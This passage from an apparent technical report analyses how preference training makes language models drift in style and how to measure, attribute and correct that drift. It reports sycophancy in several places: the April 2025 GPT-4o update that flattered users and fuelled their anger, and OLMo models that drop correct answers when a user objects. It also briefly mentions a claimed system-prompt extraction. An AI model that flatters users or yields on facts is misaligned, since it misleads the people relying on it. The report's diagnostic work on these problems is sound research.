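After training, each model answered the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts, and GPT-4o read the responses one at a time and named the most prominent feature in each of the five domains. Kim and colleagues then computed the KL divergence between the feature distributions, with the initial model's first and the trained model's second, across four training rounds, both overall and for each domain. Under Iterative DPO and SPA, the distributions had clearly diverged from the initial model's by the end, while under PFP they changed only slightly.

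The comparison with SPA is more informative than the one with Iterative DPO, because SPA used the same KL penalty strength as PFP in the online rounds (β = 0.1) and still diverged. Kim and colleagues set β to 0.01 for Iterative DPO, so some of its drift may come from the weaker penalty rather than from its reward model.

A higher β would not necessarily have stopped the drift either, because PFP's algorithm measures each round's penalty from the previous round's model, not from the initial one. Four modest steps in the same direction can add up to a large change even if each incurs only a small penalty. This is a good reason to compare every checkpoint with the initial model as well as with the previous one.

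Response length can be used to check for drift without relying on GPT-4o's labels, and it grew under both Iterative DPO and SPA. Whether it grew under PFP depends on which of Kim and colleagues' two initial DPO models is the reference. PFP's responses averaged 1,187 characters. That is 5% longer than the 1,135-character average of the initial model trained for PFP, which used system prompts describing the preferred features, and 16% shorter than the 1,409-character average of the one trained without those prompts.

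The KL results have the same ambiguity, because the paper defines the reference only as the initial DPO model. Both initial models had already drifted from the model before any preference training, and the one without system prompts had drifted further. If each method's reference was its own initial model, the charts omit more earlier drift for Iterative DPO and SPA than for PFP.

The more serious limitation is that the reference came from a model's outputs rather than people's choices. Kim and colleagues treat the initial DPO model as having captured the original distribution of preferences, but its feature shares come from its own responses to a benchmark, and its training labels came from GPT-4. If the initial model formatted its answers more heavily than people want, a method that keeps the shares steady will keep the excess formatting too. The study therefore shows that PFP preserves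 the initial model's feature shares. To test whether it also preserves what people prefer, the researchers would have to compare each checkpoint with a target drawn from people's choices on similar prompts.

### Comparing models with each other

Shares are hard to measure for features that come in degrees. Almost any response is somewhat polite, so a yes-or-no question about politeness has no natural cut-off. *Feedback Forensics* avoids the difficulty by comparing two models' responses to the same prompt and asking the extractor which one shows more of a trait. The calculation is the one for annotators' preferences, except that a rule that always picks the target model's response replaces the annotator's choice. Strength then simplifies to

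share of pairs in which the target model shows more of the trait − share in which the other model does.

It ranges from −1 to 1. Pairs in which the extractor sees no difference count towards neither share.

The researchers gave 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena to six models released in 2025 and compared every response with one from GPT-4o. The table shows the strengths for some of the 40 traits.

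| Trait | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mistral Medium 3.1 | gpt-oss-20b | Grok 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More bold and italics | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.65 |
| More verbose | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.07 | −0.21 |
| More structured formatting | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.12 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.54 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
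| Follow-up question at the end | −0.14 | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Acknowledges limitations more | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

GPT-5 used less bold and italic text than GPT-4o in about 69% of pairs and more in about 3%. It also tended to use fewer numbered lists (strength −0.31), though its formatting was only slightly less structured overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out for compliments and Grok 4 for follow-up questions. With 500 prompts, the margin of error for verbosity and structure is about 0.08, so Claude Sonnet 4 was not clearly different from GPT-4o on either.

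Measuring some traits requires prompts chosen to bring them out. The extractor found that only 1 to 2% of pairs (five to ten per model) differed in sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user who is wrong. The near-zero strengths for that trait don't show that the six models were equally sycophantic, because most prompts contained no false claim to agree with.

Strength also measures how often one response shows more of a trait than another, not how much more. Suppose GPT-4o puts one phrase in bold per response, another model puts two in bold and a third puts twenty. The second and third models would both score 1 against GPT-4o. During training, strength therefore stops rising once nearly every response shows more of the trait than the initial model's, though a count of bold phrases would still show any further increase.

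Some differences between two versions of Llama 4 Maverick came close to this ceiling. In April 2025, Meta released one version to the public, while an experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. The researchers had no access to the experimental version, so they could compare the two only because the site had published a set of its responses. They gave the same prompts to the public version. The experimental version scored 0.97 for verbosity, 0.96 for bold and italics, 0.95 for enthusiasm and 0.92 for compliments. A score of 0.97 means that it was the more verbose of the two in at least 97% of pairs. These differences are too large to be noise.

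These comparisons use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the extractor, so they include its errors. If it favors the style of Gemini models, that could affect the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The extractor rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more factually correct than GPT-4o with a strength of 0.20, the highest of the six, but its judgments of which response showed more of a trait agreed least with a person's when the trait was factual correctness.

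Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, applied the method to the narrower task of writing reports on damage and relief work from social media posts about Hurricane Harvey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini each labelled the posts and then wrote reports on 60 places. GPT-4o-mini's reports had a more analytical tone and put more emphasis on the wider community, while Gemini's were more direct and more dramatic. These differences could have come from either stage, because each model wrote from its own labels. Findeis then tested the differences on a larger set by having both models write 188 reports from Gemini's labels. Similar differences appeared even though the labels were the same, so much of the contrast probably came from the writing. Someone comparing two checkpoints of a multi-stage system can likewise change one stage and hold the others fixed.

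### Comparing with human writing

Human-written text is an appealing reference because it is plentiful and doesn't come from a model. Juzek and Ward (2025) used it to study vocabulary in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 and had two versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue each one from its first half. The Instruct version, unlike the Base version, has had preference training. The real second halves served as the human reference.

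The Instruct version used 814 words significantly more often than the Base version did, and 813 of them significantly more often than people did, so for these words, drifting from the Base version also meant drifting from human writing. "Underscore", for instance, rose from 4.3 uses per million words to 124.9.

Some of the percentages are less reliable than they look. "Nuanced" rose by more than 8,000%, but the Base version used it only 0.6 times per million words. That is one or two uses in 2.3 million words, so one more or fewer would change the percentage greatly. The list also includes "theanine", a compound found in tea. The Instruct version used it about 24 times, all of which could come from continuations of one or two abstracts about tea. Juzek and Ward used a chi-square test, which treats every use of a word as independent evidence. A bootstrap over abstracts would show how much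 the result depended on a few abstracts.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a similar three-way comparison for news, fiction, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. For each position in a text, they found the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of writing from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these runs. In all five kinds of writing, the average was highest for human text, lower for text from base models and lowest for text from fully trained models.

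Anand and colleagues also ran the texts through AI-writing detectors. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. This is strong evidence that training after the first stage gives text a recognisable style, but weaker evidence that base models write like people, because the detectors may have been trained mainly on the output of finished chatbots. The scores also don't identify which features changed, so a developer couldn't use them to decide what to correct. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length, which prevents length from explaining the other differences but also removes any drift in length from the results.

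Comparing texts with their paraphrases controls for content more tightly, because both versions are meant to make the same points. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares scientific texts with versions that a language model reworded. The originals had more brackets and common function words, while the reworded versions had more commas. A developer can count these features at every checkpoint without using a language model to extract them.

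However, distance from human writing doesn't measure error, because a model can move away from how people write while moving towards what they want to read. Few people answer a friend's question with headings and a numbered list, but many choose such an answer from a chatbot. We can distinguish this kind of drift from a harmful one only by looking at which outputs people choose.

Juzek and Ward collected such choices for the overused words. They had the Instruct version write many abstracts from the same keywords, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract contained far more of the words than the other. In 4,039 judgements, participants recruited mainly in Africa chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Even with pairs selected for the greatest possible contrast, this preference seems too slight to explain 29 times as many uses of "underscore" on its own.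 Preference training may have amplified it, but the Instruct version also differs from the Base version in its instruction tuning and safety training, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these changed its vocabulary.

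## Finding out whether the judge caused the drift

A model's increased use of lists could come from a judge that overrates them, from the example responses the model imitated before preference training, from a new system prompt, or from optimisation that exaggerates a real human preference. To attribute the drift to the judge, a developer has to show that the model would have drifted less if people had supplied the labels instead and everything else had stayed the same.

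### How much drift an accurate reward model produces

The exact solution given earlier multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose that every response with a list scores a and every other response scores b. If lists make up a share s₀ of responses before training and s afterwards, adding up the probabilities in each group gives

s = s₀ × exp(a/β) / Z,

1 − s = (1 − s₀) × exp(b/β) / Z,

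where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the first line by the second removes Z:

s / (1 − s) = [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] × exp((a − b) / β).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a list by exp((a − b)/β). A score gap of 0.64 exactly reproduces people's 65.5% preference for structure. With that gap, training raises the share of responses with lists from 30% to 45% when β is 1, and to 99.6% when β is 0.1.

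*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result for groups of people who disagree. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses that the starting model is equally likely to give, the ideal trained model gives that response 99.9999% of the time when β is 0.1. The paper gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

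In that range, even a very slight preference can have a large effect. With β just under 0.03, the 52.4% preference that Juzek and Ward measured would multiply the odds of an overused word by about 29, enough to match the rise in "underscore". This is only an illustration, because their participants judged whole abstracts, not single words. Still, it means that a large drift is poor evidence of a large bias in the labels.

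The table shows how the same arithmetic affects the search for a cause. It compares people, who choose the structured response 65.5% of the time, with a hypothetical judge that chooses it 75% of the time. The starting share is 30% in every row.

| β | Share after training on people's labels | Share after training on the judge's labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 56.3% | 11.4 |
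| 0.5 | 60.7% | 79.4% | 18.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | almost 100% | 0.4 |

With β at 1, the judge's labels raise the share by about 26 points, but people's labels would have raised it by 15, so the judge accounts for only the other 11. With β at 0.1, both models use structure nearly always, and a developer comparing them would conclude that the judge's bias hardly mattered. The comparison is most informative at a higher β or an early checkpoint, before either model uses structure nearly always.

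All of this assumes that the responses are equal apart from the feature. Real scores vary for many reasons, and Shapira and colleagues derive a version that allows for this. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the starting model's responses that have the feature, and m₀ the average among those that don't. Optimisation then multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by m₁/m₀. When optimisation is weak, the feature spreads if responses with it have the higher average score. When optimisation is strong, a few very high-scoring responses can dominate m₁ or m₀ and reverse this.

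For example, suppose lists score 0.2 lower than prose on average, but their scores vary slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.0 instead of 0.9. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the share of lists falls from 30% to 28% with β at 1 but rises to 47% with β at 0.25. A developer who looked only at average scores would expect this reward model to discourage lists.

The starting model also strongly affects the result. With β at 1 and only two possible responses, the formula in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) makes each response's final share proportional to its starting share times the reward model's preference for it. If a model starts out using lists in 99% of its responses and people prefer prose 65.5% of the time, it still uses lists in 98% of its responses after training. Someone who compared the finished model only with people's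 choices might blame the judge for the lists, even though training had slightly reduced them.

### Checking the direction of the drift

Before retraining, a developer can check whether the model moved towards the responses that the judge picks. The test described here was devised for this report and is not a published standard. The starting model writes four responses to each prompt, the judge picks the best, and the extractor labels each picked response separately. The developer then measures how far the judge's picks are from the model's outputs before training and from its outputs after training.

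The table repeats the initial and later shares from the earlier drift example and adds two invented columns, one for the judge's picks and one for people's picks from the same responses.

| Feature | Initial model | Later model | Judge's picks | People's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 30% | 25% | 22% | 28% |
| Conciseness | 20% | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Format | 30% | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Vividness | 10% | 12% | 12% | 11% |
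| Consistency | 10% | 5% | 5% | 7% |

With the judge's picks as the first distribution, the KL divergence falls from 0.180 for the initial model to 0.007 for the later one, so the later model almost matches the judge's picks. The previous section also described a model that drifted just as far from its starting point, but towards clarity. Its divergence from the judge's picks rises to 0.297, so the judge's preferences are unlikely to explain its drift.

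A fall in the divergence is weaker evidence. In this example, strong optimisation of people's own preferences could have produced the whole drift, even though the divergence from people's picks barely changes (from 0.031 to 0.035), which seems to confirm that the judge was responsible. Suppose that training on people's labels at some value of β would reproduce people's picks exactly. Before rescaling, this training would multiply the share of format by 1.33 and the share of conciseness by 0.7. Halving β would square these multipliers, giving shares of 25% clarity, 9% conciseness, 50% format, 11% vividness and 5% consistency, almost the same as the later model's.

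The judge's picks can still be used to measure the effect of selection alone. Choosing the best of n responses changes the mix of features without changing the model, so any change beyond sampling noise comes from the scores. Zhang and colleagues used best-of-n selection with a reward model they had deliberately biased towards bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of chosen responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If a judge's picks show no such rise even for large n, a developer has good reason to look for another cause.

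### Changing only the labels

Controlled training gives much stronger evidence. The developer generates one set of candidate responses from the starting model, then has human annotators, judge A and judge B each label the same pairs. The developer trains a separate copy of the model on each set of labels, using identical settings. An extractor unrelated to either judge then counts the features in all three models' responses to new prompts.

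The model trained on people's labels shows how much drift to expect from the prompts, the candidates and the optimisation. Any further drift under judge A comes from the difference between its labels and people's. The model trained on judge B's labels shows whether that extra drift is specific to judge A or common to both judges. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds.

A model trained on people's labels may drift less than one trained on a judge's labels just because people make random errors, which shrink the score gap that training can learn. If repeated pairs show how often people choose at random, replacing the same fraction of each judge's labels with coin flips would make the comparison fairer.

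This design works best for a single round of training. In online preference learning, the models write different responses after the first round, so the judges no longer label the same pairs. Later rounds show how a bias builds up, but they mix the effect of the judge's labels with that of the new responses.

### What happened when researchers changed the reward model

Zhang and colleagues came close to this design, with reward models in place of judges. They used a baseline reward model trained without the formats being studied, and three others trained with a few added pairs in which bold text, lists or both won. Each reward model scored five responses to each of about 59,000 prompts. They then trained copies of one Llama 3 model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt.

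All four trained models used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. Adding biased pairs to the reward model's data made the effect larger. Adding bold pairs led to a stronger lean towards bold text, and adding both bold and list pairs increased both formats beyond the baseline. Because the starting model and the prompts were the same, this is good evidence that a bias in a reward model can pass into the model it trains.

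The baseline reward model had shown almost no preference for lists on counterfactual pairs, yet training with it still produced more of them. Zhang and colleagues treat the rise as amplified bias, but it may have happened because the model being trained wrote responses with lists that were also better in other ways. A developer who saw only the rise could easily have blamed the reward model, even though it was nearly neutral about lists.

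Online training started from a model that rarely used bold text and focused on the reward model biased towards both bold text and lists. On counterfactual pairs, that reward model chose the bold version 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time. The table gives the share of responses with each format.

| Model | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| After offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
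| After online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| After PPO, an online reinforcement learning method | 22.7% | 46.9% |

These shares are well below the nearly 100% that the formula gives for a large score gap at β = 0.1. Training stops before the optimum, and a win rate of 80% doesn't determine the score gap. For example, a reward model that always scored lists slightly higher would have a win rate of 100%. The formula is a good guide to how a bias can grow, but it can't replace counting features in the trained model.

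The online figures also don't show how much of the rise came from the added pairs. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues include a model that other researchers trained by online DPO from the same starting point, using a reward model with more preference data and no deliberately added bias. That model used bold text in 41.5% of its responses, compared with 26.9% in Zhang and colleagues' biased run. Many reward models already favour bold text, so the 26.9% can't be attributed to the added pairs alone.

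### What happened when researchers changed the judge

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which the judge changes. Most of the paper concerns a neighbouring problem, "preference leakage", in which a judge gives extra credit to a model trained on data from that judge or from a model related to it.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B to imitate each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge the resulting students against each other. For each student, let W be its win rate according to its own teacher, and V its win rate according to the rival's teacher. The leakage score is the average over the two students of

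(W − M) / M, where M = (W + V) / 2.

Comparing two judges on the same responses largely cancels out differences in quality between the students. If the students are equally good and there are no ties, a score of 23.6% means a student wins 61.8% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the other teacher does.

That was the average score on two benchmarks for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The average was 16.4% for students of Llama and Gemini, but −0.1% for students of GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, so leakage depends on the pair of teachers. GPT-4o and Llama may simply favor similar writing.

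Li and colleagues then changed only the feedback. They trained Mistral on instructions and answers written by people, had GPT-4o and Gemini each label pairs of responses, and ran DPO separately on each judge's labels. The average leakage score fell to 5.2%, which corresponds to win rates of roughly 53% against 47%. The score was 7.7% on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and 2.7% on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval.

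From these figures, the judge's preferences seem to have reached the trained model, but only weakly. If the two judges disagreed on 30% of comparisons, the margin of error would be about five points on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval, so the AlpacaEval result could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also gave an untrained model four of a teacher's answers as examples and got scores of −4.2% and −1.1%. These scores give some idea of how far from zero the measure can be when there is little or no leakage.

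The contrast between 23.6% and 5.2% is more useful for finding a cause, because a model seems to pick up far more of a teacher's habits by imitating its answers than by learning from its choices. Many developers use one model both to write training answers and to judge. If they replaced it as the judge but kept its answers in the earlier training data, much of the drift might remain, and they could wrongly conclude that the model's preferences hadn't contributed to the drift.

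Li and colleagues also looked for the features of responses that contribute to the leakage. A separate classifier, given a student's responses, could tell which of three teachers had trained that student with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing, so the students had recognisable habits. When another model rewrote the responses to remove distinctive style, the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%. But changing only the wording also lowered it, to 11.2%, so part of each fall may come from passing both students' responses through the same rewriting model.

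This also affects the choice of evaluator for a judge-swap experiment. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was still 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it was 2.8%. An evaluator from the same family as judge A may therefore overrate the model trained by judge A. Counting features avoids most of this problem if people have checked the extractor.

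Few studies trace a bias from a judge to a trained model. Zhang and colleagues counted features in the trained models, but they added the bias directly to the reward models. Li and colleagues used real judges but measured win rates instead of features. Neither experiment included a model trained on people's labels for the same pairs, so neither shows how much drift people's own preferences would have caused.

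### Looking inside the model

Counting features in responses shows what changed but not which internal changes satisfied the training objective. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) study these internal changes with sparse autoencoders, which here break down a language model's internal activity instead of the difference between two responses. They left two Gemma 2 models (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) unchanged and trained a small add-on that can turn individual internal features up or down.

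A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into groups such as style (formatting and punctuation) and alignment (ideas like honesty and safety). In the 9-billion-parameter model, preference training raised style features from about 12% of the active features to 42% and lowered alignment features from 19% to 9%. The smaller model changed in the same direction.

A feature can become more active without helping the model fit the labels, so Ferrao and colleagues switched off the add-on's changes to one group at a time and measured the training loss, which is lower when the model fits the labels better.

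| | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All changes kept | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Without changes to alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Without changes to style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |

The add-on relied more on style, but the larger model could fit the labels almost as well without the style features. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new add-on for that model with those features unavailable, its loss was 2.62, close to the original 2.46. For the smaller model, the loss rose much further, to 3.90.

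The experiment has other weaknesses as evidence about ordinary training. The add-on made the larger model write much worse, cutting its AlpacaEval win rate from 34.7% to 0.2%. Training without style features raised it only to 5.6%. Training also used no KL penalty, and Ferrao and colleagues suspect this let the add-on push style features to extremes. The sorting of features agreed only moderately with people's sorting.

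The study also doesn't identify whose preferences the model learned. The labels came from ArmoRM, the reward model that also labelled most of the Skywork data. Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM chose bold text in 98% of counterfactual pairs but was almost neutral about lists, so a bias toward some kinds of formatting may have been in the labels from the start. Training the same add-on with human labels for the same pairs would show whether the reliance on style goes away.

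### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of drift in a deployed model shows how hard it is to find the cause afterwards. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

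OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

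Changes that look harmless when tested separately can have this effect together. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores an agreeable response 0.5 lower than a frank one, and two changes each add 0.3 in favour of agreement. With either change alone, the agreeable response still scores 0.2 lower and training discourages it, but with both it scores 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an agreeable response by 0.14 with one change and by 2.7 with both.

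OpenAI's account is good evidence about how the update got through testing. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, its other evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The users' approval also fits the explanation that user feedback rewarded agreement. If so, the thumbs signal may have measured people's immediate reactions accurately, and the mistake was to treat those reactions as a measure of what people want.

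The account doesn't establish that the thumbs signal caused the drift. OpenAI doesn't report training a version of the update without it, and gives no figures for sycophancy before and after. Restoring the old model reversed every change at once, so the improvement that followed can't be attributed to any one of them. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

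Fortune (2025) reported a competing explanation. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found wording changes that could have caused the flattery. This remains one person's claim. OpenAI's emergency change shows that a new prompt could reduce the flattery, but it doesn't show that the old prompt caused it, because a prompt can also suppress behaviour that came from training.

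Telling these explanations apart would take new experiments. Running the updated model with the old system prompt would take little compute and would test the hacker's explanation directly. Training a model with every combination of the three changes that OpenAI names would take eight runs. If the company could do only one, the most useful would be the full update without the thumbs signal, because it would show whether the other changes were enough to make the model sycophantic.

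## Correcting the feedback data before training

A developer who finds that the labels favour a feature too strongly can reverse some labels, delete some pairs or add new ones, and then train as before. Most experiments on these corrections test only a reward model, to see whether its scores changed. Only a few show whether a language model then wrote differently.

### Reversing labels

Movva and colleagues made the smallest change, reversing up to 1,000 labels in LMArena releases that held about 240,000 votes before filtering. In these pairs, users had voted against a refusal that was the right response to a toxic request. They started with the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B.

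RewardBench 2 is a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the correct response highest. Guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right. The reward model trained on the original labels got 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 labels before training raised its safety score to 46.2%, while its scores for mathematics, instruction following and other skills changed by no more than the margin of error.

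That is a large gain for 1,000 labels, though the reward model still got most of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues didn't train a language model with it. They also report no separate test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a reward model that had learned to score refusals higher in general might do badly.

Reversing these labels overrules the people who voted. A developer can justify this on the grounds that a vote records only what the user wanted, while instructions for hurting someone also affect people who had no vote. It would be hard to argue instead that the voters made a mistake, since they wanted an answer and chose the response that gave one. In Coyne's terms, a developer who reverses the labels treats annotators as extending the designers' judgement, not as representing the public. This is easier to defend for LMArena than for a carefully selected panel,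 because LMArena's voters are whoever visits the site.

The argument doesn't apply to every label a developer might dislike. LMArena users also voted against responses that avoided sexual roleplay, and Movva and colleagues count this as another potentially unsafe preference. Fiction between an adult and a chatbot affects outsiders much less, so a developer who reversed those labels would mainly be enforcing its own policy. In either case, the relabelled data can no longer be used as a reference for human preferences on that feature.

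The same 1,000 labels also affect public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's Elo ratings, which rank models by their wins and losses, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into one it would win about 66% of the time.

### Reversing or deleting

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared reversing preference pairs with deleting them, retraining OLMo 2 7B each time. The developers of this open model had published its 378,341 preference pairs, which GPT-4o had labeled by grading responses from a pool of 20 models. Before DPO, the model almost never complied with harmful requests. After DPO, it complied about 7% of the time when the request included a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

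To find the pairs responsible, the researchers compared patterns of activity inside the model from before DPO:

behaviour vector = average activity for the new, harmful response − average activity for the old refusal,

pair vector = average activity for the preferred response − average activity for the rejected one.

If a training pair's vector points in nearly the same direction as the behaviour vector, training on that pair should push the model towards the unwanted behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vector over 150 prompts, ranked every training pair by its similarity to that average, and changed the top 30,000, or 8% of the data. In some of the pairs their analysis surfaced, GPT-4o had graded a harmful answer above a refusal.

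Deleting the 30,000 pairs cut the rate of harmful responses to 2.9%, a fall of about 63%. Reversing their labels cut it to 1.7%, a fall of 78%, but also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to about 68% and made the model refuse more safe prompts.

Reversing preference labels shifts the data more than deleting the same pairs. Suppose a harmful answer beats a refusal in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Deleting 200 of those 600 leaves it winning 400 of 800, or 50%, while reversing the same 200 leaves it winning 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Reversal also requires a stronger justification, because the developer has to believe that the other response was better, not just doubt the label.

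Deletion has worked less well for formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test with biased pairs planted among 71,600 others, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Filtering out format-biased pairs removed only part of the resulting bias and substantially lowered the reward model's score on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a reward model can favour bold text even after training on data with no bold text.

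### When no single pair is to blame

Deletion works only if a limited number of pairs carry the bias. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a case where the bias was not confined to a limited set. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had a simulated user dispute its answers in 11 different ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

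The 260,000 preference pairs contained no obvious cause of the sycophancy. Only 11 showed a user correcting a fact, and none of these rewarded the model for giving up a correct answer. Blank and colleagues used Xiao and Aranguri's method to remove up to 60,000 pairs, but sycophancy barely changed.

The cause seems to be which model wrote each response. In nearly half of the pairs, no judge compared the two responses. Instead, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. But the larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user's objection. Blank and colleagues suggest that DPO taught the student whatever distinguished the two models, including this tendency, even though no single pair displayed it.

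They tested this by training a model on only the Qwen pairs. It gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% of the time with every label reversed. Reversing every label is useful for finding the cause, but not as a correction, because it trains the model to prefer a much weaker model's answers. Across 15 student models trained on answers from different pairs of writers, the logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

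A more practical correction is to change which models write the responses. Training on the other large part of the data, in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from 23 models, produced less than half of the original rise. A developer could go further by testing each candidate writer for sycophancy and pairing writers with similar rates. The correlation suggests this would help, but the paired responses would still have to differ enough in quality for the student to learn from them.

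### Balancing by length

If longer responses usually win, a developer can balance the data so that they win only half the time. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) describes length-balanced sampling, which splits the pairs into those where the preferred response is at least as long as the other and those where it is shorter. Sampling equally from both groups stops length alone from predicting the winner.

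This can go too far. Suppose that the longer response wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs. The developer keeps all 4,000 pairs that the shorter response won and a random 4,000 of the 6,000 that the longer one won. If people choose the longer response in some kind of pair with probability p, its odds of winning in the balanced data are

(4,000 / 6,000) × p / (1 − p).

Where people have no preference, balancing lowers the longer response's win rate from 50% to 40%. Where the longer response contains a step that the shorter one leaves out, balancing might lower its win rate from 80% to 73%. The correction is exact only if length bias gives longer responses the same advantage in every pair and longer responses aren't better in any other way. Otherwise, balancing also penalises useful detail.

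Bu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in practice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that balancing weakened the link between reward and length but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a more sensible target, which is that length shouldn't change the reward when two answers are equally correct. Meeting that target requires pairs that differ in length but not in correctness, and ordinary datasets contain few of them.

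### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote new pairs to make up for what their data lacked. For each of their five features, they:

1. labelled both responses in the Skywork pairs for the feature;
2. selected pairs in which neither response had it;
3. had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it;
4. paired the original preferred response with this rewrite, and labelled the rewrite as the loser;
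5. trained the existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature.

For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from being too unusual. On average, the reward models' miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table below shows the changes in percentage points, which varied greatly by feature.

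| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% range for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both rises could be due to chance, but they would be expected because the reward models hadn't overrated either feature. Training them to dislike both would move them further from human preferences.

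This happens because the feature loses in every added pair. If two responses differ only in jargon and people prefer the jargon version 20.9% of the time, as they did here, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with a score gap of ln(0.209 / 0.791), or −1.33. If jargon always loses, a larger penalty always fits better, so the penalty grows until training stops. People preferred the structured version about 90% of the time, so the gap for structure should be about +2.1, and the added pairs push the score in the wrong direction from the start.

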